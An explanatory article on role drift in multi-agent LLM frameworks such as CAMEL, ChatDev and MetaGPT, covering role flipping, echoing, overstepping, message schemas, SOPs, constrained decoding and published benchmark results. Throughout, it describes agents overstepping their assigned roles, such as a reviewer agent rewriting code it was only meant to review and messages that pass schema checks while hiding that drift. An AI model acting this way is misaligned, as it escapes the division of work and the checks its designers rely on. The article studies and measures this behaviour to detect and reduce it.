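# Message schemas and standard operating procedures in multi-agent LLM frameworks: do they keep agents in their roles?

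## Roles, messages and procedures in teams of language-model agents

A multi-agent LLM framework is software that divides a task among several agents, each of which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text piece by piece. One agent may plan a piece of software, another write it and a third check it for faults. Among the best-known frameworks, CAMEL pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, while ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company with managers, programmers and testers. Designers try to keep agents in their roles with fixed steps and message formats. Agents still stray, as when a reviewer starts writing code or the agent that should follow instructions starts giving them. Such failures are called role drift, and it is not obvious how much fixed steps and formats reduce it.

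### Where a role is written down

According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, an agent consists of a model, the tools it can use and the instructions that define its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), instead divides an agent into a model and a harness, which is the ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompt (the text that goes into the model), processes the answer, runs any tools and repeats these steps until the task is complete. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time, including its role.

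An agent's role is its job, including its duties and limits. Designers usually define it with natural-language instructions in the prompt (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Mind Your Own Role*). These definitions can be short. In the experiments of Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025, *Echoing*), the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the input, opened with the agent's identity. The barest version was one sentence telling the agent that it was a customer booking a hotel room. The prompt then gave an objective and a private description of what counts as a good outcome. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*) call limits of this sort "soft" and say that they weaken over many rounds of conversation.

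Limiting an agent's tools can partly enforce its role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists typical tools for common roles, giving the coder a code interpreter and the reviewer no tools. A reviewer without an editing tool cannot change a file, but it can still write out a new version of the file in its message.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes an agent as a base model, a system prompt and tools, and points out that most frameworks use the same base model for every agent, so the programmer and the reviewer are often the same model. The paper proves that one model in a single running conversation can then produce the same distribution of transcripts as the whole team, if before each turn it is given the next agent's system prompt and the history that agent would have seen. The proof assumes that the tools give the same result for the same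 input, that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that the model's output is generated deterministically or with shared random numbers. Under these assumptions, the model receives the same input at every step in both arrangements. The reviewer's model can write code as well as the programmer's, so whatever keeps the reviewer from doing so has to come from its prompt, its tools or the history it is given. The proof doesn't cover teams that mix different models, though their roles are also mostly prompt text.

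The history deserves a closer look, because much of it is in somebody else's voice. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, write out the exchange between their two agents as equations. Let $M_t$ be all the instructions and solutions up to round $t$. The agent that gives instructions, $U$, produces the next one from that record, and the agent that carries them out, $A$, responds to the record plus the new instruction:

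$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$$

Both messages then become part of the record that the agents read in the next round. After ten rounds, each agent's input is a few lines of role description followed by a long transcript, roughly half of it written by its partner.

Frameworks usually label each message with its writer. In one example from *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), an agent receives its current conversation as a sequence of turns, each with the speaker and the words spoken. But the model receives labels and words in one long sequence, and another agent's words may still affect the role it plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot goes on playing the character it has played in the dialogue so far, so a user can coax it, on purpose or by accident, into a part that its designers never intended. The paper discusses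 human users, but messages from another agent enter the context in the same place and may have the same effect.

### One small task, done twice

Suppose someone wants a Python function called `average` that returns the mean of a list of numbers. A framework assigns the job to a programmer agent prompted to write and revise the code, and a reviewer agent prompted to point out faults without editing the code.

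In an open chat, the harness only passes messages between the agents. The programmer posts a one-line function that divides the sum of the list by its length. The harness calls the model again with the reviewer's prompt and the programmer's message, and the reviewer answers that an empty list would cause a division by zero. The harness includes that remark in the programmer's next call, and the exchange continues until one of them declares the work complete. The harness passes on any reply, even if the reviewer asks a question, makes small talk or pastes in a whole new function.

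The alternative is a standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed sequence of steps that sets which role acts when and what document it must deliver. The idea comes from human organisations, and van Duijn and colleagues describe how MetaGPT turns such procedures into sequences of prompts, with documents moving from role to role as on an assembly line. For the `average` function, the SOP might require the programmer to deliver code and the reviewer to deliver a review. If the review asks for changes, the programmer gets another turn, up to three rounds. Ordinary code enforces the order, so the reviewer gets no turn until the programmer has delivered code.

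The review itself now has to be a message in JSON, a common text format in which every piece of data has a named field:

```json
{
  "sender": "reviewer",
  "verdict": "revise",
  "content": "average([]) divides by zero. Decide what an empty list should return."
}
```

A message schema defines the fields a message must have and the type of value each may hold. The schema here could require `sender` to be "programmer" or "reviewer", `verdict` to be "approve" or "revise", and `content` to be a string. The `sender` field is a speaker field, which identifies the agent that wrote the message. The `content` field is a free-text field, which accepts any string. Software can check a message against the schema after it arrives, or use constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing a badly formed message.

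Real schemas look much like this one. Roitman gives a minimal example with a sender, a receiver and one of eight message types, such as "request", "propose" or "reject". It also has a `content` field for natural language and a `metadata` field whose values can be anything. Before the message reaches the next agent, a small function turns it back into prompt text containing the sender's name, the type and the content, in that order. The receiving model therefore gets the same sentences as it would in an open chat, plus a few extra words.

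When the reviewer's verdict is "revise", the task goes back to the programmer. This is a handoff, the transfer of a task from one agent to another with some or all of its history. In the SOP above, the surrounding code makes the handoff. In OpenAI's agent software, as documented in *Handoffs*, the model starts it by calling a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. Designers also choose how much of the history to pass on. Roitman distinguishes passing on the full history, a summary, or only the most relevant excerpts, and OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* mentions filtered history and structured metadata as options. A full history gives the receiving agent the most information, but also the most text written by agents in other roles. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes systems in which agents, instead of sending each other messages, leave information in a shared memory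 for others to check later.

The reviewer could return the same JSON message, but with a corrected function and the words "Fixed it, use this version" in the `content` field. This message would pass every check even though the reviewer has done the programmer's job, because the sender is correct, the verdict is one of the two allowed values, and the content is a string.

The worked example of a software team in Roitman has the same gap. Its code searches for the word "APPROVED" anywhere in the reviewer's answer, so an answer that ended with "NOT APPROVED" would count as approval. If the word is missing, the code passes the entire answer to the coder as feedback for the next round, without checking that it contains any feedback.

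### Flipping, echoing and overstepping

The reviewer that repairs the function shows one form of drift. Agents can also drift in other ways, and a measurement that detects one form may miss the others.

Role flipping means that two agents swap roles. Li and colleagues saw it when the agent that should have followed instructions suddenly began to give them, and its partner obeyed. In the `average` example, the programmer might write to the reviewer, "Add a check for the empty list and send me the new version." If the reviewer then sends code, the two have swapped roles. *Under the Surface* (2024) applies "role-flipping" more loosely to any case in which agents accidentally adopt others' roles.

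Echoing occurs when an agent takes on its partner's identity, language or goals. Shekkizhar and colleagues coined the term for conversations between agents with separate interests. In their example, a customer's agent begins to talk like the hotel it is bargaining with. An echoing reviewer might write, "I'm happy with how short my function came out, and I'd like to ship it today." The reviewer is now speaking as the programmer, although it has given no orders and written no code.

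Role overstepping occurs when an agent does another role's work, as when a reviewer writes, "The empty list crashes it, so I rewrote the function." The agent may still sound entirely like a reviewer. Yang and colleagues formally define overstepping as any behaviour that falls within the responsibilities in another role's instructions, so whether an agent has overstepped depends on how those instructions are worded. A reviewer who quotes a corrected line to explain a fault has overstepped if the programmer's prompt reserves "all code" to the programmer, but perhaps not if it reserves only "the final implementation".

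Flipping changes which agent directs the other, so a measure has to look at both agents and the order of their turns. CAMEL makes this fairly easy because its prompts require one agent to begin with "Instruction:" and the other with "Solution:". A program can search for messages where a speaker uses the other's opening. It would miss a flip that kept the required opening ("Solution: now you write the check"), and it would not flag the echoing reviewer, who gives no instructions.

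Detecting echoing requires comparing an agent's language and decisions with both its own identity and its partner's. Shekkizhar and colleagues used another language model as the judge. It read the complete conversation and both identities, then reported whether either agent had echoed the other, which one, and the first message where it showed. A judge with those instructions could reasonably decide that the overstepping reviewer had not echoed its partner, because its perspective and aims are still a reviewer's.

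Overstepping requires a map of who owns which work. Here too researchers often use a judge model, which checks each agent's record of behaviour against the division of roles. Zhou and colleagues propose a numerical measure instead. They convert each agent's behaviour and each role description into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text, and compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ between the behaviour of agent $i$ and the description of role $j$. They then rescale the similarities for each agent so that they add up to 1. If every agent resembled only its own description, the resulting table would be the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The role clarity score falls as the table moves away from that ideal:

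$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \mathrm{softmax}(S) - I \rVert_F}$$

Softmax is the rescaling step, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As an invented example, suppose the programmer's row is a perfect (1, 0) and the reviewer's row is (0.4, 0.6), meaning that 40 per cent of the reviewer's resemblance is to the programmer's description. The distance is then about 0.57 and the score about 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The measure takes little computation and gives a graded score, whereas a judge gives a yes or no. But it measures resemblance rather than conduct, and a careful code review is bound to use much of a programmer's vocabulary.

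### Prevention, detection or neither

Agents can produce working software without keeping to their roles. If the reviewer repairs a function itself, the function may run perfectly and please the user, but nobody has reviewed the repair, which was the reason for having a reviewer. Both agents can also stay in role and still deliver a function that crashes. A message schema might raise the success rate for reasons unrelated to roles, for instance because agents misread each other less often. Task success and role-keeping therefore need separate measurements, and a gain in one is weak evidence about the other.

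Structure could prevent drift outright. If so, a team that follows a schema or an SOP should drift less often than one that chats freely, when the two share a model, tasks and role prompts and differ in no other way. Whoever scores the messages should see them without their labels, because a judge may otherwise take `"sender": "reviewer"` as evidence that the reviewer behaved like one. It also matters which form of drift declines. An SOP that never gives the programmer a turn to issue orders will almost certainly reduce flipping, but that would not show whether the reviewer's reviews contain what they should.

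Alternatively, agents might drift as often as before, but the structure might make the drift easier to detect. For instance, a reliable speaker field lets a program pick out every message from the reviewer and search it for code. Evidence for this explanation would be that drift is about equally common in structured and unstructured teams, but a checker using the trace (the full record of messages and actions in a run) finds more of it or finds it sooner in the structured team, without raising more false alarms. Detecting drift can also help prevent it if the framework rejects the offending message and asks for another. An experimenter would then have to count rejected drafts separately from accepted messages to tell whether the agents drift less or the framework only catches the drift.

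The remaining possibility is that drift continues inside valid messages. Every message would fit the schema and every step of the SOP would finish in order, but the free-text fields would contain as much drift as the open chat, and the checker's results would not improve. Drift could also change form without becoming rarer, which a study that counted only flips would record as prevention. For example, fewer programmers might give orders while more reviewers paste finished functions into `content`.

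## CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT: fixed procedures and what their authors measured

CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT all appeared in 2023, when many agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. CAMEL's two agents hold one long conversation under strict prompts, ChatDev's agents hold a series of shorter ones, and MetaGPT's agents mostly exchange documents. Each paper reports that its design beats some alternative, but the comparison is nearly always of the quality of the finished solution or software. There is much less evidence about whether the agents kept to their roles, and the most useful early figures come from outsiders who later searched CAMEL's transcripts.

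### CAMEL's paired prompts

A CAMEL session starts with a human's idea and two roles. In one example from Li and colleagues, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a more specific task, which is to build a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on their sentiment. The trader then acts as the "AI user", which gives instructions, and the programmer as the "AI assistant", which carries them out. Both are language models, and no human takes part from this point on. The trader first asks for the necessary Python libraries, and the programmer replies with the commands to install them.

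Each agent has its own system prompt, and the two prompts nearly mirror each other. Li and colleagues wrote them as if the partner were addressing the agent. The programmer's prompt opens by stating who "you" are and who "I" am, followed by "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The programmer must start every answer with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." It must also decline any instruction it cannot carry out and explain why. The trader's prompt also bans flipping roles, but the trader must always instruct, one instruction at a time, and must not ask questions. It must give each instruction either with an input or with the input given as "None", and it may add nothing else. When it considers the task complete, it replies with a fixed end-of-task marker.

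Only some of this concerns roles. The "Solution:" opening and the demand for specifics are meant to discourage vague answers. The instruction-and-input format copies the layout of datasets that teach models to follow instructions, because Li and colleagues wanted to reuse the conversations as training data. Without the end-of-task marker, the agents might keep thanking each other indefinitely.

Even with these prompts, Li and colleagues found four recurring failures in the conversations they generated with GPT-3.5. Only one was role drift, in which the assistant began to give the instructions. They add that the assistant should avoid asking questions, since a question can help cause this reversal. In other cases, the assistant only repeated the instruction it had received, or sent what they call a "flake reply", in which it promised work ("I will...") but did none. Some pairs also got stuck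 in a loop of thanks and goodbyes, in a few cases apparently aware of it but unable to leave.

CAMEL therefore has a second safeguard in ordinary code, which ends the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, if the user gives none for three rounds, if either agent reaches the model's length limit, or after 40 messages. The first rule can't keep the assistant in its role, because it applies only after the assistant has left it, but it does stop the two agents from continuing with their roles reversed.

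### Role flipping in CAMEL's transcripts

Li and colleagues illustrate these failures with examples, and *Under the Surface* counts one of them in CAMEL's own AI Society dataset. The dataset has 25,000 conversations, covering ten tasks for every combination of 50 user roles and 50 assistant roles. The detector counts a flip when the AI user uses the assistant's opening, "Solution:", or the assistant uses the user's, "Instruction:". It treats a message containing both words as normal, and the paper calls a message containing neither an interruption.

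By this measure, which concerns role-keeping rather than task success, agents flipped roles in 2.94 per cent of the conversations even though the prompts banned it. How much the ban helped is unclear, because there is no comparable figure for conversations without it.

Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset. *Under the Surface* takes this as a sign that the model has trouble holding its role as a conversation grows. The two averages are weaker evidence for that than they look. A long conversation has more messages in which something can go wrong, so conversations with flips would be longer than average even if every message carried the same small risk. Under that assumption their expected length depends only on the mean length $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the conversations. With an invented standard deviation of 9 messages,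 which is possible when conversations can run to 40, it comes out almost exactly at the observed value:

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = 14.4 + \frac{9^2}{14.4} \approx 20$$

The flips rarely occur in the first six messages. Nearly every conversation lasts at least that long, so a constant risk would produce many early flips. Drift therefore seems to become more likely as the transcript grows, at least after the opening exchanges.

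In both transcripts that the paper prints, the AI user copies the assistant, which the counts don't show. In the first, the AI user plays an accountant and the assistant plays an actor who helps with the books. After three ordinary instructions, the accountant apologises for a supposed error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. The actor repeats it, and the accountant answers with "Solution:", the opening required of the assistant, and a near-copy of what the actor had said three messages earlier. In the second, the AI user plays a social media manager and sends back a zoologist's list of suggested guest speakers word for word, including the phrase "Based on my expertise". Li and colleagues described a failure in which the assistant takes command, but that happens in neither transcript, so these flips are at least as close to echoing.

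Interruptions appear in 26.12 per cent of conversations, and 8.22 per cent of those also contain a flip. These figures imply a flip rate of only about 1.1 per cent in conversations without an interruption. When a conversation has both, the interruption comes first 88.8 per cent of the time. The detector's rules count the accountant's request for an instruction as an interruption, though the accountant had arguably already left its role by then. Confusion may cause both interruptions and flips, so the correlation doesn't show whether interruptions themselves do any harm.

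All the flips in the dataset come from the AI user. CAMEL's stopping rules may partly explain this, because the harness ends a conversation as soon as the assistant gives an instruction but lets the user go three rounds without giving one. The flip rate also varies up to tenfold across the occupations the AI user plays. The paper found that neither conversation length nor perplexity (how predictable the text is to a model) accounts for this variation, and it remains unexplained.

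Li and colleagues evaluated the quality of CAMEL's solutions. They took 100 tasks from AI Society, had GPT-4 condense each conversation into a final solution, and compared it with a single direct answer from GPT-3.5. In 453 human judgements, CAMEL's solution won 76.3 per cent of the time and lost 10.4 per cent, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 as a judge preferred CAMEL at a similar rate, both on these tasks and on 100 programming tasks. The judges never saw the conversations, so two agents that had swapped roles halfway through could still win. The comparison is also a little unfair to the direct answer, since GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, wrote CAMEL's final text.

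### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses CAMEL's paired prompts within a longer procedure. It lists role flipping and repeated instructions among the reasons agents that only exchange replies fail to make progress.

ChatDev follows the traditional waterfall model, in which each stage of software development finishes before the next begins. Its three phases are design, coding and testing. Coding is divided into writing the program and completing whatever is missing, and testing into a code review, in which the agents read the program, and a system test, in which they run it. With design, that makes five subtasks. The roles include chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. In every subtask exactly two agents talk to each other, one as instructor and the other as assistant. In the code review, for example, the reviewer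 asks for changes and the programmer makes them. A subtask ends when two rounds of revision leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

When a phase is over, the harness extracts the agreed solution and discards the rest of the conversation. If $M_j$ is the full conversation of phase $j$, $\tau$ the extraction step and $P_{i+1}$ the fixed prompt for the next phase, then that phase starts from

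$$P_{i+1} \cup \tau(M_1) \cup \tau(M_2) \cup \dots \cup \tau(M_i)$$

In the `average` example, the reviewer would receive the function and the agreed design, but none of the messages that the programmer exchanged while writing the function. Qian and colleagues left these out because models could read only a limited amount of text, and because they expected agents to concentrate better with less of it. This might also help agents stay in role, since each phase begins with a fresh role prompt and very little dialogue, and the flips in CAMEL's transcripts tended to come late. But ten rounds of instruction and reply make 20 messages, about as many as in the average CAMEL conversation that contained a flip. Qian and colleagues did not report flips, so the benefit is only plausible.

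ChatDev also includes a deliberate role reversal. Vague instructions often lead a model to write code with missing or invented parts. In what Qian and colleagues call communicative dehallucination, the assistant first asks the instructor for specifics, such as the exact name of an external library and the class it needs. The instructor answers, and the two repeat this exchange as often as necessary before the assistant delivers its solution. ChatDev uses this procedure during code completion, review and testing.

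This is close to the behaviour that Li and colleagues warned against, but ChatDev's procedure gives the assistant a turn for questions. Whether a message counts as drift therefore depends on what the procedure allows, and a detector that treated every request from an assistant as a role flip would constantly raise false alarms in ChatDev. Qian and colleagues tested the mechanism only by its effect on the software, which got worse without it. They didn't test whether agents that are allowed to reverse roles briefly also do so when they shouldn't.

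### MetaGPT's documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) removed most of the conversation between agents in *MetaGPT*. They worried that agents in role-playing frameworks waste effort on idle chatter. Their example was a product manager and an architect who greet each other and ask about lunch. In MetaGPT, every agent instead delivers a document in a prescribed format, following an SOP modelled on a software company.

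In MetaGPT, the work passes through five roles. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document with goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a pool of requirements. The Architect uses this to write a system design, which includes a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between parts of the program and a diagram of the order in which those parts call each other. The Project Manager breaks the design into tasks, roughly one per code file. The Engineer writes the files, and the QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes tests and looks for bugs. Each agent has a profile with a name, a goal and constraints, and skills suited to its job. For instance, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code.

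MetaGPT's agents publish their documents in a shared message pool that all of them can read. To avoid irrelevant reading, each role subscribes to certain kinds of document, and it starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. The Architect, for example, waits for the requirements document and mostly ignores what the QA Engineer writes. Subscriptions don't restrict access, since any agent can still retrieve what it needs from the pool.

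This procedure leaves little room for the kind of role flipping seen in CAMEL, because the Engineer has no turn in which to give the Product Manager orders. It does not ensure that a document's content is right, as a sample run in the MetaGPT paper illustrates. The user asks for a program for drawing pictures, but the requirements document describes a tool that reads the colour of a point on the screen. The Architect's system design is for the same colour tool, and under the heading for anything unclear, the Architect writes that the requirement is clear. The paper probably combines material from two separate runs. Still, a check of the format alone would not have caught the mismatch, since the prescribed headings are the same for every program.

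MetaGPT's last component is executable feedback. In early versions, the reviewing step missed errors because the model mistook faulty code for correct code. Hong and colleagues therefore had the Engineer write and run unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code), then debug the code against the requirements and the design, with at most three retries. This gives the Engineer some testing work, while the paper's description of the QA Engineer includes fixing bugs. The two roles overlap by design, so anyone counting how often agents overstep their roles in MetaGPT first has to decide which role is responsible for fixing bugs.

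### Opposite winners

Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev and found MetaGPT well ahead. Qian and colleagues made the same comparison and found the reverse.

| | Hong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 chosen from a set of 70 | a set of 1,200 in 40 categories |
| Meaning of "executability" | human grade from 1 (fails) to 4 (flawless) | share of programs that compile and run |
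| Executability, MetaGPT | 3.75 | 0.41 |
| Executability, ChatDev | 2.25 | 0.88 |
| Lines of code, MetaGPT | 251 | 153 |
| Lines of code, ChatDev | 78 | 144 |
| Running time, MetaGPT | 541 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Running time, ChatDev | 762 seconds | 148 seconds |

The main result in the ChatDev paper is a "quality" score of 0.3953 for ChatDev and 0.1523 for MetaGPT. The score is the product of executability, completeness and consistency. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, and consistency is the similarity in meaning between the code and the original request, as computed from vectors. Because the three measures are multiplied, a difference in any one of them changes the quality score by the same ratio. ChatDev's quality score is about 2.6 times MetaGPT's, mostly because its executability is 2.1 times as high. Their consistency scores are nearly equal, at 0.80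 and 0.76.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Five of Hong and colleagues' seven tasks are well-known games such as Snake and 2048, and the other two are small data-handling programs. MetaGPT without executable feedback averaged 3.36 on all 70 of their tasks, compared with 3.67 in the main comparison, so the selection seems to have raised its score somewhat. Seven tasks is also a very small sample, and ChatDev's grades in the appendix range from 1 on the game 2048 to 4 on the spreadsheet program.

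The underlying model probably matters more. Qian and colleagues ran every framework on GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues tried different models on five of their tasks, and MetaGPT's executability score was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. A procedure that requires long design documents may need a model that can write good ones and follow them, which would put MetaGPT at a particular disadvantage on GPT-3.5. This is a guess, because neither paper tested both frameworks on both models.

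The two papers may not have compared the same software. ChatDev wrote 78 lines of code in 762 seconds in one paper and 144 lines in 148 seconds in the other. Different tasks could explain some of the difference, but both projects were also changing quickly in 2023, and each team knew best how to get good results from its own system.

Human judges don't resolve the conflict either. In Qian and colleagues' test, people preferred ChatDev's software to MetaGPT's in 88 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4 preferred it in only 57 per cent. The safest conclusion is that neither framework kept an advantage when the tasks, model and metric changed. These figures all measure the finished program, not how the agents behaved.

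### What the ablations removed

Both papers also report ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. These are more relevant to the question of roles, because both teams removed roles.

Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from all the agents' system prompts and kept the rest of the procedure. In other tests, they stopped the chain early at various points or removed the deliberate role reversal.

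| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after writing the code | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.251 |
| Stops after completing the code | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.369 |
| Stops after code review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.372 |
| Full chain | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.395 |
| Without role reversal | 0.470 | 0.840 | 0.309 |
| Without role descriptions | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.221 |

(The quality scores in the last two rows are slightly below the products of their components, which would be 0.315 and 0.231. The ranking stays the same.)

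Removing the role descriptions hurt the results most. Qian and colleagues read the dialogues to find out why. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, but without that line it wrote command-line programs. A reviewer described as careful about bugs was more likely to find some, whereas one without a description gave general remarks that led to few changes. Role descriptions therefore affect what agents produce, but here they work partly as an extra specification of the product. An agent can follow the line about graphical interfaces and still take over the reviewer's work.

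The code review raises quality only from 0.369 to 0.372, because more programs run afterwards but fewer are complete. The reviewer may still have done its job well, as the dialogues contain many specific complaints about missing functions and imports. With a score this insensitive, it would be hard to tell a reviewer that stayed strictly in role from one that quietly rewrote the program.

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with whole agents removed. On two tasks, an Engineer working alone scored 1.0 for executability and needed 10 human corrections. Adding a Product Manager raised the score to 2.0 and cut the corrections to 6.5. Adding an Architect as well raised the score to 2.5. All four roles in the table, which leaves out the QA Engineer, scored 4.0 with 2.5 corrections. The cost rose from about $0.92 for the Engineer alone to $1.39 for all four.

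Removing a role from MetaGPT also removes the document that role writes. Without the Architect there is no system design, and the Engineer has to work from the requirements alone. The gain from adding roles could therefore come from the division of labour or from the written plan, whoever wrote it. Having a single agent write all the documents in order and then the code could separate these explanations. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a reason to expect little difference between that single agent and separate roles when every role runs on the same model.

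MetaGPT was also tested without executable feedback, the step in which the Engineer runs its code. ChatDev's programs needed 2.5 human corrections on average, compared with 2.25 for MetaGPT without the feedback and 0.83 with it, so nearly all of the saving in human labour came from this step. In contrast, most of the gain in executability was present without the feedback. ChatDev scored 2.25, while MetaGPT scored 3.67 without the feedback and 3.75 with it.

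On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, the roles and documents seem to have contributed very little. MetaGPT solved 85.9 per cent of the problems, which Hong and colleagues compared with OpenAI's published figure of 67 per cent for GPT-4 alone. When they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged 72.4 per cent with a plain prompt and 81.2 per cent when a program extracted the code from the surrounding text. Executable feedback added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without it MetaGPT would have solved about 81.7 per cent. That is half a point more than a single GPT-4 call with code extraction, if the versions of GPT-4 were comparable. Short functions hardly need an architect, though, and the SOP may be worth using only on larger programs.

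None of these ablations counted how often an agent left its role. Other researchers did later count overstepping in both ChatDev and MetaGPT.

### MetaGPT's procedure on newer models

In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) partly test whether stronger models make better use of a fixed procedure. They ran MetaGPT's original 2023 code, chosen because it faithfully follows the SOP in the MetaGPT paper, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared it with systems including a team of equals with no leader, a leader with four workers, and their own system, LATTE. In LATTE, a lead agent and four workers share a graph of subtasks that shows who is doing what and which subtasks depend on others, and they can change the graph as they learn more.

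The first task was to analyse a table of 400 employee records with unhelpful column names and three hidden patterns. The second was to repair a signal-processing library in which Mieczkowski and colleagues had planted eight bugs. The third was to add six new modules to a text-processing library. Each team attempted each task ten times with each model.

MetaGPT had the lowest average accuracy, at 33.9 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for LATTE, 73.9 per cent for the leaderless team and 70.1 per cent for the leader with workers. It was also the slowest, taking 11.5 minutes for a successful run compared with 3.7 for the leaderless team. These figures measure task success and efficiency, and they come from a paper that promotes a competing design.

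Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between MetaGPT's SOP and their tasks. Each role works from the previous role's document rather than the shared files. The Architect decides at the outset where the code goes, which may not be where the tests look for it. The plan is also final before anyone has run any code, so the Engineer cannot discover halfway through that two functions share a helper, or which bugs the library contains. MetaGPT's designers had in mind a company that builds a new program from a one-line request, but two of the three tasks here involve existing code. The leaderless and leader-worker teams also had the advantage of receiving the latest test results at the start of every round.

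A variant of LATTE helps to separate these causes. It uses the same software, but the lead has to fix the whole plan in advance and nobody can revise it. This variant scored 57.6 per cent overall. In debugging, where the work becomes clear only as it proceeds, it scored 44 per cent, while the adaptable version solved everything. In the library extension, where the required functions were known from the start, both versions scored 40 per cent and MetaGPT scored 6 per cent. MetaGPT's fixed plan can't explain so large a gap, because the LATTE variant had one too. The more likely cause seems to be files in the wrong place, or some other mismatch between MetaGPT's documents and the existing library.

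So the rerun is poor evidence against SOPs in general. It does show that agents can follow the prescribed order, each delivering its document, and still produce something that doesn't fit the task, and that stronger models alone did not fix this.

In the same experiments, Mieczkowski and colleagues counted how often an agent overwrote work that another agent had finished earlier. This count is closer to a measure of role-keeping, but it covers only the newer team designs, not MetaGPT. Overwrites averaged 35.4 per run in the leaderless team, 22.8 with a leader and workers, and 4.3 in LATTE, where every subtask in progress has a named owner. An overwrite may be a legitimate repair, and in a team of equals no agent has an exclusive role to overstep. Still, the drop suggests that explicit ownership of subtasks, which a program can track, may prevent agents from overwriting each other's work better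 than a leader's messages do.

### The frameworks since

MetaGPT's original pipeline has become a standard baseline for newer systems. CAMEL is still available as a software library, and CAMEL-AI, the project behind it, advertises its role-playing module as "zero-role-flip" collaboration in which user and assistant never switch. Its listed built-in rules are essentially those of 2023: remember who you are, never flip roles, begin with "Solution:" and end with "Next request." CAMEL-AI also describes role flipping, flake replies and endless loops as challenges that agents in the framework overcome. Today's models may well follow these rules more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, but under much the same rules, roles flipped in about one in 34 GPT-3.5 conversations. CAMEL-AI would need a new count to support its claim of zero flips.

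## What a message schema can and cannot guarantee

CAMEL's agents could ignore the rule about opening with "Solution:" because it was only a line in their prompts. Software can enforce a format more firmly, either by rejecting a badly formed message after the agent writes it or by preventing the model from writing one. Both methods control only the form of a message, so they can keep an agent in its role only as far as the designer can express that role as a message format.

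### Checking a message and constraining it

Designers commonly write message schemas in JSON Schema. Besides listing fields and types, a schema can make a field required, restrict it to certain values (`enum`) or limit the length of a string (`maxLength`). JSON Schema permits extra fields unless the designer sets `additionalProperties` to false. Without that setting, a reviewer agent could add a `new_code` field to an otherwise correct review, and the message would still pass.

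In validation, the model writes without restriction, and a program then checks the finished message against the schema. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the harness can return the error to the model and prompt it to try again.

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can choose as it generates text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a completion engine, a program that tests whether the text so far, plus a given token, would still satisfy the constraints. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a JSON object, where only a quotation mark (to begin a field name) or a closing brace can follow the opening brace. The decoder sets the probability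 of every disallowed token to zero, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from those that remain.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) writes this as a formula. Let $p_t(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$, and $V_t$ the set of tokens that can continue a valid message. The new probability is

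$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]$ is 1 if token $v$ is valid and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model assigned to valid tokens.

Suppose a reviewer has reached the `verdict` field, which accepts only "approve" or "revise", and that each word is a single token. With invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

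| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.60 | 0 |
| revise | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| approve | 0.15 | 0.375 |

Here $Z_t$ is 0.40, and dividing 0.25 and 0.15 by it gives the last column. The most likely word would have indicated that the reviewer had repaired the code itself. The mask removes that word, but the history that made it likely is still in the context, and the reviewer may still paste its repair into a text field.

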